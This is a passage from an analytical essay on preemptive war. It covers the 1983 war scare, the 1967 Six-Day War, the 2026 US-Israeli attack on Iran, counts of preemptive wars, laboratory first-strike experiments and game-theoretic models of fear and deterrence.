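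Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the steps leading to the use of nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts that in the imaginary war, fighting spread from Yemen, Syria and Iran until Soviet forces had taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Soviet intelligence already had a programme, known as VRYAN or RYaN, to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Some historians believe that the exercise looked like such a sign and that Soviet leaders came close to attacking first.

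*Standing on the Brink*, The Nation's review of a book by Taylor Downing, calls those November nights the most dangerous since the Cuban missile crisis. According to The Conversation, Soviet forces went on high nuclear alert, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, chose not to respond. Simon Miles rejects most of this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which found that RYaN was nowhere near operational at the time and that the Soviet Union and its allies watched the exercise calmly.

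Miles makes it hard to believe that RYaN drove the Soviet Union to the brink of war, since an unfinished warning system cannot have produced much of a warning. A few people in Moscow may still have been frightened. But even in the more alarming account, the Soviets went on alert without attacking, and Perroots did not respond with an alert of his own. In Schelling's model of two warning systems, a disturbance grows only if each side reacts to the other. Perroots's decision would have stopped it from growing, however frightened the Soviet leaders were.

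During the 1980s the Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a semi-automatic system often called Dead Hand, in case an American strike killed the leaders before they could order retaliation. If nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. Blair disliked leaving so much to automation and a handful of people. But leaders who trust such a system have less reason to fire on a warning, because their missiles could still be launched after they were dead. Perimeter also added the risk that the system itself might fail.

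### Forces that cannot wait

A side that can absorb a strike has time to check whether an alarm is real. In the American alarms this took a few minutes, and leaders who expected to lose their whole force in those minutes would have been under much more pressure to act. Smaller nuclear powers may still face that pressure. Defense Priorities cites Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that precise modern weapons have made nuclear arsenals much harder to protect. AI may add to the problem by helping to find hidden forces. Defense Priorities also cites Vipin Narang's argument that a small nuclear state has reason to "go early and go massively" in a crisis. A North Korean leader who expects to lose his missiles in the first hours of a war has much the same problem as an American president with exposed bombers in 1958.

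## The wars of June 1967 and February 2026, and how rare preemptive war is

American strategists in 1958 feared that an enemy would destroy their bombers on the ground. Israel destroyed Egypt's bombers this way on the morning of 5 June 1967, and its attack is still the standard example of preemption. The American government gave a reason similar to Israel's for attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Political scientists have tried to count preemptive wars, and the strictest count found only three since the Napoleonic Wars.

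### Three weeks in 1967

The crisis began on 13 May 1967, when Soviet officials gave Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria, Egypt's ally. The next day the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, began moving his army into the Sinai desert, next to Israel. His chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, went to Syria to look for the Israeli troops and found no sign of them, but Egypt kept sending more divisions into Sinai. Egypt then told the United Nations peacekeepers on the border to leave. On 22 May Nasser announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. The straits were the only sea route to the port of Eilat, where Israel received most of its oil, and Israel had warned for ten years that it would treat a closure as an act of war.

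Israel called up its reservists, who made up most of its army. Their absence from farms, factories and bus companies soon slowed the economy. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol's cabinet split evenly over whether to attack, and on 28 May it decided to give the United States more time to reopen the straits. Two days later Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt. On 4 June the Israeli cabinet voted for war.

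The first Israeli aircraft reached Egypt at 8.45 the next morning, Cairo time, when the dawn patrols had landed and many senior officers were still driving to work. Israel sent almost its whole air force and kept only twelve fighters at home. Before noon its pilots had destroyed about 280 of Egypt's 420 or so combat aircraft, most of them on the ground. Within six days Israel had taken Sinai and Gaza from Egypt, the West Bank from Jordan and the Golan Heights from Syria.

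Egypt had made this easier by parking its aircraft outside, without concrete shelters. Israeli ground crews could refuel and rearm a plane in under ten minutes, so the same pilots could return before the Egyptians recovered. An army that had lost its air force also had no cover in the desert. Israel was exposed too, since it had few airfields and Egyptian aircraft in Sinai could reach them within minutes.

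Striking first affected Israel's likely losses more than its chances of winning. American intelligence expected Israel to win quickly even if Egypt struck first, and President Lyndon Johnson told the Israeli foreign minister so on 26 May. But Israeli generals expected to lose many more soldiers if they waited.

The Egyptians thought they could safely wait. On 2 June Nasser told his commanders to expect an Israeli attack within two or three days. He had ruled out striking first, because Egypt would then look like the aggressor and might have to fight the United States as well. His air force commander objected, but estimated that an Israeli first strike would destroy no more than a fifth of the aircraft. It destroyed about two-thirds. Van Evera argues that governments often exaggerate the advantage of moving first, but Egypt underestimated it and left its aircraft in the open, which made an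 attack more tempting.

### Whether Egypt was about to attack

The best evidence that Egypt meant to attack is a plan called Operation Dawn. Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who commanded the armed forces, had prepared air strikes and an advance into southern Israel for 27 May. The historian Michael Oren recounts in *Six Days of War* (2002) that Nasser cancelled the operation only hours beforehand, after American and Soviet messages showed that Israel knew about it. On 26 May, Nasser had said publicly that if war came, Egypt's aim would be to destroy Israel.

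By June Nasser had chosen to let Israel attack first. His vice-president was due in Washington on 7 June for talks, and tens of thousands of Egyptian soldiers were still fighting in Yemen. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff during the war, told a French newspaper in 1968 that he did not believe Nasser had wanted war. Menachem Begin, who joined the Israeli cabinet during the crisis, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troops in Sinai did not prove an attack was coming, and that Israel had decided to attack. Begin was then defending his invasion of Lebanon as a war of choice, so it suited him to describe 1967 the same way.

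Nasser probably wanted a political victory without a war, but Israeli ministers could not be sure of that on 4 June. Their fear of an attack was reasonable, even if mistaken, because they knew that Egypt had come close to attacking a week earlier and they had not heard what Nasser told his commanders on 2 June.

Even the 1967 war was partly preventive, because Israel's leaders had other reasons to fight. Proof that Egypt would not attack that week would have given them more time, but it would not have reopened the straits or let the reservists go home. Jordan's pact with Egypt had worsened Israel's military position, and further delay might have worsened it more. If Nasser had kept the straits closed, Israel might well have attacked later in the summer.

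Schelling's idea of reciprocal fear also fits the crisis imperfectly, because both governments expected an attack but only one acted on that expectation.

### Counting preemptive wars

Dan Reiter made the best-known count of preemptive wars in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). He classed a war as preemptive if the attacker fought mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. Among 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980, he counted three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War, though he also found that other motives mattered in all three.

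China's entry into the Korean War is the weakest of the three cases. In the autumn of 1950 an American-led force was advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had warned through the Indian ambassador that China would fight if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between the two Koreas, but officials in Washington thought he was bluffing. Chinese soldiers began secretly crossing the border river on 19 October, marching at night, and attacked in full strength in late November.

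Surprise gave the Chinese a large advantage. But the United States was not about to invade China, and the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, was more worried about what American troops on his border might do in later years. He also wanted to save a communist neighbour and raise China's standing. That makes the intervention look more preventive than preemptive. The July crisis of 1914 is also a doubtful case, so Reiter's count may be too high.

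Reiter attributes the small number mainly to politics. A government that strikes first looks like the aggressor and can lose the support of countries whose help it needs. For this reason, France kept its troops back from the frontier in 1914 and Nasser held back his air force in 1967.

The clearest example came six years later, early on 6 October 1973, when the Israeli government learned that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked permission to bomb Syria first. The prime minister, Golda Meir, refused because she thought Israel would need American help and might not get it if it struck first. The attack came that afternoon. Israel had much better evidence of an imminent attack than in 1967, but it now held Sinai and the Golan Heights, so an invader had further to go and waiting was less dangerous.

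A government also preempts only if it is convinced that an attack is days or weeks away. Few crises reach that point, and a government that sees an attack coming has time to offer a concession or move its aircraft.

*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) gives a much higher figure. Lindley examined 79 wars from 1816 to 1997, using databases that record who started each war and which states were "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to change the existing order. He counted a war as preemptive or preventive if a state content with that order attacked a revisionist one. His best estimate was that 29 percent of the wars qualified, and other ways of applying the rule gave 19 to 33 percent.

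| | Wars examined | What counts | Wars found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reiter | 67, from 1816 to 1980 | The attacker mainly feared an attack in the near future | 3 |
| Lindley | 79, from 1816 to 1997 | A satisfied state attacked a revisionist one | About 23 |
| Van Evera | Major wars since 1740 | A real or imagined first-move advantage plausibly contributed | 7 |

Reiter and Lindley may both be roughly right. Lindley's databases do not show whether an attacker feared a threat a week away or ten years away, so he could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. If Reiter's count is about right, most of Lindley's 23 wars were preventive.

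Lindley's rule can also misclassify wars. It would include a war in which a satisfied state, without any fear for itself, attacks to punish a neighbour or rescue an ally, and it would leave out one in which a revisionist state strikes because it expects an attack. Some evidence supports his reading, however. The states he classed as preemptive or preventive attackers had on average less than half the power of the states they attacked, while revisionist attackers were at least twice as strong as their victims, and weak states seldom attack strong ones unless they are worried about something.

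Van Evera includes any war in which the reward for moving first did some harm, even if nobody feared an imminent attack. His list includes Reiter's three wars and adds the War of the Austrian Succession in 1740, Germany's invasion of Norway in 1940, and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956 and 1973. In 1973, for example, Egypt and Syria used surprise to try to regain lost territory, not to forestall an Israeli attack.

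These counts include only wars that happened, so they don't show how likely a tense crisis is to end in a preemptive attack. Estimating that would also require counting the crises in which both sides feared an attack and neither attacked. Counting wars also gives a short border war the same weight as the First World War, which killed about nine million soldiers. If fear of a surprise attack added even modestly to the risk of that war, it did more harm than dozens of smaller wars.

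### How large the advantage has to be

Research on bargaining suggests another reason why preemptive wars are rare. War costs lives and money, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a peaceful settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail, Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, is that neither side can convincingly promise not to strike first.

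Suppose A and B both want a territory worth 1, and the winner of a war would take all of it. A wins with probability p₁ if it strikes first and with the lower probability p₂ if B does. War reduces A's payoff by c₁ and B's by c₂, measured in the same units as the territory.

A can get p₁ − c₁ on average by attacking, so it will refuse any smaller share. If B attacks, A wins with probability p₂, so B can expect 1 − p₂ − c₂. B will therefore let A have at most p₂ + c₂. A peaceful division that satisfies both exists only if

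p₁ − p₂ ≤ c₁ + c₂.

The left side is how much striking first raises the odds of winning, and the right side is the total damage war does to both opponents. In the table below, the territory is worth 100 points and war does 15 points of damage to each opponent.

| A's chance of winning if A strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Room for a deal |
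|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| 60% | 40% | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| 65% | 35% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | 55 | 45 | None |

In the last row, A insists on at least 55 points and B will give up no more than 45. Each would attack even if it were certain that the other would not, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the second row, as in the stag hunt, a deal such as 50–50 is better for both sides than attacking, and only fear or a mistake could lead to war.

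Surprise must change the odds a great deal to outweigh the costs of war to both sides. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* concludes that this seldom happens and that preemptive wars should therefore be uncommon, which is consistent with Reiter's count.

Surprise can also reduce the attacker's losses without changing its chance of winning, which is closer to what Israeli generals expected in 1967. If each side would lose only 5 points from war when it strikes first, instead of 15, the room for a deal shrinks from 30 points to 10, even though each side's chance of winning stays at 50 percent.

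Smaller advantages can still help cause a war by leaving less room for error. Suppose A thinks war is equally likely to do B 15 points of damage or 5. If surprise brings no advantage, A can demand 55 points, which B will accept in either case. If A demands 65, B is as likely to fight as to accept, and war is worth only 35 to A, so A would average 50. A therefore demands 55, and there is no war.

Now suppose the odds are 60 and 40 percent, and A expects to strike first if talks fail. The safe demand falls to 45 points, but a war that A starts is also worth 45 to A. A therefore loses nothing by demanding 55, and half the time that demand leads to war, even though 45 points for A would have satisfied both sides whatever B's costs were.

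A first-strike advantage also gives governments a reason to hide their strength, which makes such mistakes more likely. In Fearon's example, Russian leaders refused to compromise with Japan over Korea and Manchuria in 1904 because they thought Japan would not dare to attack. The Japanese had better intelligence and thought they had an even chance of winning if they attacked at once. They could not explain this to the Russians without revealing their plan and making it less likely to work. China had the same problem in 1950. Zhou's warning might have been more convincing if the Americans had known how many Chinese soldiers were crossing the river, but China would have lost the advantage of surprise if it had moved them openly.

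Powell (2006) later showed that preemptive and preventive wars have the same underlying cause. In both, power may shift quickly, and the side that would gain cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. A rising state takes years to gain that strength, while a state that launches a successful surprise attack can gain it in a morning. Powell applied the same reasoning to territory such as the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground is stronger in the next dispute.

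### The attack on Iran in 2026

Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day air war in June 2025, which the United States joined by bombing three Iranian nuclear sites. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran together. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit more than 1,000 targets by the next day. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, called the attack "pre-emptive" and said its purpose was to remove threats to Israel.

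That day, American officials told reporters that Iran might have been about to strike American forces, "perhaps preemptively". On Sunday, officials privately told congressional staff that they had no intelligence of such a plan, according to a Reuters report in the Bangor Daily News (2026). They still called Iran's missiles and allied militias an imminent threat.

On 2 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a different explanation (ABC News, *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack*, 2026). He said that Israel was going to attack Iran, and that Iran would respond by attacking American forces, no matter who had attacked it. According to Rubio, this response was "automatic" because Iranian leaders had already given field commanders their orders, and the United States would suffer more casualties if it waited to be attacked.

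This differs from the case of the householder and the burglar because three people are armed. The householder expects his own friend to shoot at the burglar, and knows the burglar will then shoot at both of them. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) points out that this doubles the uncertainty. The United States had to predict what Israel would do and then how Iran would respond.

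To illustrate the argument, suppose the United States expects to lose 100 points if it waits and Iran attacks it, and 60 points if it joins the first attack and destroys some of the Iranian missiles on the ground. It should join if the expected loss from waiting is more than 60 points.

| | Chance that Israel attacks | Chance that Iran then hits US forces | Expected US loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
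| Iran's leaders decide when the time comes | 90% | 50% | 45 |
| Iran's response is automatic | 90% | 100% | 90 |
| The response is automatic, but the US holds Israel back | 10% | 100% | 10 |

In the first row, the United States waits because Iran might spare American bases. If Iran makes its response automatic, it will no longer spare them, and the United States does better to strike. The automatic response was meant to strengthen Iran's deterrent, but it leads the United States to attack.

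Iran still had good reason to delegate the orders. Israel had killed several of its top commanders in the first hours of the 2025 war, and a government that expects to lose its leaders needs someone else who can retaliate. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for the same reason, but it also had submarines and missiles that could survive a first strike and fire later. Iranian launchers that stood ready to fire were easier to find and destroy, so their crews could not wait long before firing.

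Preparations of this kind are also easy to misread. A launcher in a firing position looks the same whether its crew has orders to attack or to retaliate. All Israel News' *Secretary Rubio* (2026) quotes Rubio as saying that Iran had positioned its missile forces in advance and activated them within an hour of the first strike. Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* reports that the officials who warned on Saturday of Iranian preparations left out that Iran was preparing to retaliate for an Israeli attack.

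The last row of the table contains the main objection to Rubio's argument, which is that a government able to restrain its ally has a much better option than striking first. Israeli officials told Axios that their prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was highly unlikely to have attacked without President Trump's approval, and that he would have postponed the strike if Trump had wanted to continue negotiating. Just Security adds that the two countries had planned the attack together for months. The United States had therefore helped decide on the Israeli strike, but Rubio treated it almost as if it were outside American control.

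Iran's threat to American bases probably relied on American influence over Israel. By threatening American forces as well as Israel, Iran gave the United States more reason to prevent an Israeli attack. Such a threat can work only on a government that would rather avoid the war, and it gives a government already inclined to fight another reason to start early.

Iran also might not have hit American forces if Israel had attacked alone. In June 2025 Iran fired at Israel for more than a week but attacked an American base, in Qatar, only after American bombers had struck its nuclear sites. Iranian leaders may have changed their orders since then. But the speed of their response in 2026 does not prove Rubio right, because by then the United States had attacked Iran too.

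Other officials, and Rubio himself, gave reasons that do not depend on an imminent attack. Trump's announcement of the war, in PBS News' *Read Trump's full statement on Iran attacks* (2026), focused on Iran's nuclear programme and on future missiles that could reach the United States. Arab News' *US intel did not suggest a preemptive strike from Iran* (2026) reported that an official told the Associated Press of a "golden opportunity" to kill much of the Iranian leadership. Rubio said on 2 March that the operation "needed to happen" in any case and that the Israeli plan explained only its timing. Four weeks later, in JNS's *Rubio says Iran at its ‘weakest point’*, he argued that Iran would otherwise have had thousands more missiles in two years, a closing window much like the one German generals saw in 1914.

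Trump contradicted Rubio on 3 March. Asked whether Israel had forced his hand, he replied that he might have forced Israel's, and that in his opinion Iran was going to attack first (transcript from Senate Democrats, 2026). The next day his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, described that opinion as "a good feeling" the president had, and said that a call with Netanyahu may have affected the timing (Michigan Public, *What the Trump administration says about why it went to war*, 2026). Neither offered evidence of an Iranian plan to attack. Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned two weeks later, saying he could not support the war in good conscience (Kim, *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*, 2026).

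Trump may sincerely have expected an Iranian attack, but talks were still under way, and Oman, the mediator, said they were making progress. If his government mainly feared an Iranian strike on its bases, it could have asked Israel to wait while the talks continued.

Rubio's comparison of casualties also covered only the opening blows. The choice was between a possible Iranian strike and a whole war, which continued after the first attack destroyed Iranian missiles. As late as August, Rubio was telling allied ministers that the United States did not expect to start new strikes "for the time being", according to Axios' *Rubio tells allies U.S. shifting from strikes to sanctions on Iran* (2026). If including the later fighting raises the 60 points in the example above 90, waiting is the better choice even when Iran's response is automatic and Israel is almost certain to attack.

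Fear of Iranian retaliation may have affected which day the United States attacked, but the evidence that it affected the decision to go to war is weak. The attack would probably not count as preemptive under Reiter's rule, but it would probably count towards Lindley's combined total, as a war by two states that wanted to stop a revisionist state from growing stronger.

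## Laboratory experiments and later models: does fear alone make people strike?

Governments that attack usually have several reasons, which is why historians still disagree about 1914 and 1967. In a laboratory, experimenters can remove most of those reasons by putting two strangers with no quarrel in separate rooms and making sure that neither can profit from an attack. They can then see whether either attacks anyway.

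Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave each of two Japanese students 1,500 yen and a red button on a screen. Either could press within 60 seconds. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, and the other lost 1,000 yen and the ability to press. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. Nobody had a reason to press out of greed, since even a successful attacker ended up with 1,400 yen instead of 1,500.

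Half of the 32 students in the first experiment pressed their button. Some might have pressed out of spite, to finish ahead of the other player. The experimenters therefore also tried a version in which only one player had a working button. That player had nothing to fear, and only one of 26 students pressed. The comparison is good evidence that fear alone can make people strike.

In money terms, this is the simple game Schelling started from. If both players press, each is equally likely to be faster, so each gets 950 yen on average. If that outcome counts as 0 and peace as 1, a successful surprise attack is worth h = 0.82 and being attacked is worth −0.82. A player who cares only about money should press if the other is more than 1 − h, or 18 percent, likely to press.

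*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) and *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) repeated the game with smaller sums, but an attack still cost 100 yen.

| Experiment | Starting money | Loss if attacked | h | Chance of attack above which pressing pays | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
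| 2013, first experiment | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 0.82 | 18% | 50% of 32 |
| 2013, second experiment | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 0.82 | 18% | 30% of 132 |
| 2016, one against one | 500 yen | 400 yen | 0.60 | 40% | About 40% of 50 |
| 2017 | 1,000 yen | 500 yen | 0.67 | 33% | 19% of 176 |

In the 2013 experiment, fear led enough students to press the button that pressing became the better choice. In the 2017 experiment, only 19 percent pressed, so a player who had known this would have done better to wait.

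When questioned afterwards, the 2017 students who had pressed remembered worrying more that the other player would be faster (5.5 on a seven-point scale, against 3.7 for the rest). Of the 34 who pressed, 17 said they would have been happier if neither player had pressed, and only five preferred a successful attack. People may invent such reasons after the fact, but the answers are consistent with the one-button experiment.

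Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, used a longer game. Two players earned money over many rounds, and in any round either could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far, earned much less afterwards and could not strike back. They compared four versions of the game to separate the effects of spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and less hostility where players trusted each other. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, report that up to 80 percent of players in this game struck, although nobody could profit by it. The many rounds may help explain the high figure, since a player who waits has to trust the other again in every round.

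Abbink, Dong and Huang then let the players buy rockets for one Australian dollar each. A strike worked only if the attacker had more rockets than the victim. If they had the same number, a strike ruined both players, much as an attack on a country with a second-strike force would ruin both sides. Strikes became much more common when one player started half a rocket ahead, so that the numbers could never be equal. This supports Schelling's view that a victim's ability to hit back restrains even a frightened player.

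### War without fear of attack

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) removed fear of attack instead of greed. A rising player and a declining player divided 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising player made an offer but could not attack. The declining player either accepted the offer or fought for all 20 tokens. Fighting cost each player 5 tokens, and the declining player won 80 percent of fights in the first stage but only 30 percent in the second.

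Fighting at once was worth an average of 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage, and nobody could enforce a promise about the second. A declining player who cared only about the average payoff should therefore always have fought. If the chance of winning the first fight was 70 percent, fighting was worth only 9 tokens, and the rising player could offer more than that to keep the peace.

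The players were 470 students in Nanjing, who each played 20 rounds. In the main versions, they earned about ten US dollars in an hour.

| Version | What calculation predicts | Share of games with war in the first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Declining player wins 80% of early fights | War | 57% |
| Declining player wins 70% of early fights | Peace | 41% |
| Rising player must keep its promise | Peace | 44% |
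| Players can exchange messages first | War | 29% |
| Same two players in every round | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens each | Peace | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 token each | War | 72% |

A closing window of opportunity can evidently cause wars unrelated to fear of attack. But many students fought when calculation favoured peace, and many more kept the peace when it favoured war. Some declining players rejected unequal offers even when fighting was likely to leave them with less, which looks more like a demand for fairness than a fear of decline.

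Messages halved the number of wars and seem to have helped the two players settle on an equal split. However, the rising player's announced plan for the second stage had little effect on whether the declining player fought. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 in the first stage, only 8 percent of declining players fought.

### From students to governments

Abbink and his colleagues admit that a student who loses a few yuan is in a very different position from a government that may lose hundreds of millions of people. Higher stakes could make people either more or less likely to strike first. In the Nanjing experiment, war was rarer when fighting cost more, but a frightened player also has more reason to strike first when being attacked would be a disaster.

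Governments have other choices besides pressing a button or waiting, and they must consider what their allies will think. The students who pressed were anonymous, so they had no reputation to lose, and Dan Reiter gives the risk to reputation as the main reason preemptive wars are rare. On the other hand, the students had no history of conflict with each other. In the 2013 and 2017 experiments, some players were grouped by arbitrary tastes, such as a preference for Klee or Kandinsky, and showed no extra aggression towards the other group. Nationality may matter more. In Gries's *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict*, American, Chinese and Japanese students played the button game, and the Chinese and Japanese attacked foreigners more often than compatriots.

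Mifune, Hizen and colleagues also tested groups of three, who talked for five minutes before deciding. A group facing another group attacked about as often as one person facing another, but a group facing one person attacked about twice as often. The experimenters had expected people to attack groups more often, out of greater fear, but people did not. One possible explanation they give is that the groups wrongly expected a lone player to panic and shoot first. That would be the fear of another's fear that Schelling was looking for, but nobody asked the groups what they had expected.

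The experiments are therefore more useful for learning what makes strikes more or less common than for estimating how often a government would strike. They do show that people who are neither aggressive nor greedy sometimes attack first.

### How a little doubt can destroy peace

The students knew the payoffs but not how nervous their partners were. Schelling's model, in which fear either added nothing or made war certain, left out such private information.

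Real governments often see the same event differently. In an example from *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, Athens enlarges its navy only to preserve the existing order and assumes that Sparta understands this, but Sparta sees the new ships as a threat. Each may be confident in its own view and unaware that the other sees it differently.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, modeled the effects of even very small differences of this kind. Two sides choose in every period whether to keep the peace or attack. Each period of peace is worth π to each side, and a payoff in the next period counts for a fraction δ of the same payoff now. Lasting peace is worth Π = π/(1 − δ) to each side. For example, if π is 10 and δ is 0.9, Π is 100. Any attack ends the peace for good and gives each side one of the payoffs below.

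| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | Π | S |
| **Attack** | F | W |

F is the payoff from a successful surprise attack, W from a war in which both attack, and S from being surprised. F is larger than W, and W is larger than S.

If both sides know all the payoffs, peace can last whenever Π is at least as large as F. The damage a side would suffer from a surprise attack makes no difference, because neither side expects one.

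Now suppose that the value of peace varies a little and that each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. A government with a very low estimate will attack regardless of what the other side does. A government with a somewhat higher estimate would like to wait, but it attacks too because the other side's estimate may be very low. That gives a government with a still higher estimate a reason to attack, and so on up to some cut-off.

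A government whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off sees about an even chance that the other side's estimate is lower and that it will attack. Better intelligence does not change this. It brings the two estimates closer together but does not show which of them is lower. With even odds, waiting is worth (Π + S)/2 and attacking is worth (F + W)/2, so peace can survive only if

Π − F > W − S.

In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, the predatory incentive, F − Π, is what a side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. The preemptive incentive, W − S, is what it would gain by attacking an opponent who is also attacking. When both sides know everything, only the predatory incentive matters. When they have a little doubt, the two incentives add up, and a large enough fear of surprise can make them attack even when neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

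Even when the condition holds, doubt does not rule out war, because a side that is sure it will be attacked still does better to attack.

In Schelling's simple game, where peace is worth 1 and the other payoffs are h, 0 and −h, the condition becomes 1 − h > h, so h must be less than one half. Schelling's players could tolerate an h of 0.9 if the chance of an unprovoked attack was below 10 percent, but with private doubts they could not, however small that chance was. This result probably overstates the danger with real people, since h was above one half in all the button games and the majority still waited in most of them. The students may not have followed the chain of suspicion very far, or they may have trusted strangers more than the theory allows.

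### Why more weapons can help or hurt

If both sides acquire more weapons, war becomes worse for everyone, so F, W and S all fall. With full information this always helps peace, because only F matters. With doubt, it helps only if F + W − S falls, and that sum rises if the weapons hurt a surprised victim much more than they hurt anyone else.

In the invented example below, lasting peace is worth 100 to each side.

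| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | Peace must be worth more than (full information) | Peace must be worth more than (a little doubt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spears | 70 | 40 | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Automatic rifles | 60 | 30 | −30 | 60 | 120 |
| Nuclear weapons, well hidden | −200 | −210 | −220 | −200 | −190 |
| Nuclear weapons, exposed | −20 | −100 | −300 | −20 | 180 |

Rifles make a surprise attack less profitable than spears do (60 instead of 70), so two fully informed sides have less reason to fight. But rifles also make being surprised far worse. A little doubt is then enough to destroy the peace, since peace would have to be worth more than 120 to survive it. With well-hidden nuclear weapons, war is so bad for everyone that it hardly matters who starts it.

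Chassang and Padró i Miquel offer this as a reason why nuclear weapons may have helped to keep the Cold War from becoming open war, while semi-automatic weapons seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The nuclear part of the argument assumes that the advantage of striking first shrinks as arsenals grow. In the last row, that advantage does not shrink. The weapons are just as destructive, but a first strike can destroy most of the victim's weapons before they are used, so the incentive to preempt is larger than it was with rifles.

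The same reasoning suggests that great inequality can help peace. An overwhelmingly strong side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and a very weak side gains little by shooting first. But the weak side must still be able to seriously hurt an attacker, or the strong side will attack out of greed. The rocket experiment is consistent with this. A lead of only half a rocket made strikes more common there, but it let one player ruin the other without risk, so the weaker player had no way to deter an attack.

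### When a shield for one side weakens peace

In 2002 the United States began to deploy a new missile defence and said that it threatened nobody, because it could only reduce the damage from an incoming attack. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, used their model to test this claim. A shield protects its owner from a surprise attack, but it also protects the owner from retaliation after attacking first. In the model, if both sides know all the payoffs, giving one of them a shield always makes peace harder to keep, because it weakens the other's power to punish.

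With doubt, a shield also has a calming effect. Its owner has less to lose from being surprised and so less reason to strike out of fear. Whether this outweighs the loss of deterrence depends on when the shield does its work. Suppose that it saves the owner x in the first round after a surprise attack, improves the owner's payoff by y in any round when both sides are fighting, and takes z from what the enemy gains by surprise. The shield helps peace only if

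x > y/(1 − δ) − z + δyz/[(1 − δ)(w − s)],

where w and s are the payoffs for a single round from open fighting and from being surprised.

Suppose that surprise leaves its victim 10 points worse off than open fighting would, that y is 4 and that z is 2. If the next round counts half as much as the present one (δ = 0.5), the shield helps peace when it saves a surprised owner more than 6.8 points. If the next round counts nine-tenths as much, the shield would have to save more than 45 points, which is impossible because the victim loses only 10 from being surprised. A patient aggressor cares about all the later rounds in which the shield will blunt retaliation, but the shield relieves fear only in the first round.

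The warning against one-sided shields therefore does not hold if the two sides care mostly about the immediate future, or if the shield helps a surprised victim far more than anyone else. A government that expects war within days may care mostly about the immediate future, so the same shield could weaken deterrence in ordinary times but calm its owner in a crisis. Concrete aircraft shelters come close to meeting the second condition. They would have saved much of Egypt's air force on the morning of 5 June 1967, but would have helped Egypt less in a war it had started.

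Chassang and Padró i Miquel think an alliance can be better than a shield at preventing war if the ally promises to help only when its partner is attacked first. The promise makes a surprise attack less disastrous for the partner but does not protect it if it strikes first. Golda Meir's refusal to strike first in October 1973 shows how such conditional help can restrain a government. But if the ally cannot tell who started the war, its help works like a shield and may make war more likely.

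### When aggression provokes and when it deters

In the models so far, each side has more reason to attack the more likely the other is to attack. Economists call such actions strategic complements. Actions are strategic substitutes if an aggressive opponent gives a side reason to back off, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight at each other and each would rather swerve than crash. Jervis used the stag hunt and chicken as models of different conflicts, and asked how to tell which one applied.

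Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, try to answer this with a model of two sides that share a territory. Either can challenge the other by moving troops forward and claiming more land. Each side has private information about how much it would lose by doing so, which depends on such things as foreign sanctions and applause at home. If only one side moves, the other can concede or fight. If both move, they go to war.

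They find that when war does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, each side becomes more aggressive if it expects the other to be aggressive. Otherwise each side backs down from a tough opponent, as in the game of chicken. A large first-mover advantage makes it more tempting to catch the other side waiting, but also worse to be caught. The fear of being caught outweighs the temptation if losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount pleases. If leaders instead see the territory as all or nothing, perhaps because of national prestige, the game is always like chicken.

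Suppose that a share x of the territory is worth √x, that each side starts with half, and that they are equally strong. One side's aggression can then encourage the other's only if war costs each side less than about 21 percent of the value of the whole territory. If war costs 10 percent, the side that moves first must also win at least 79 percent of the time. Few armies could count on such odds, so on these assumptions most disputes over land would resemble the game of chicken.

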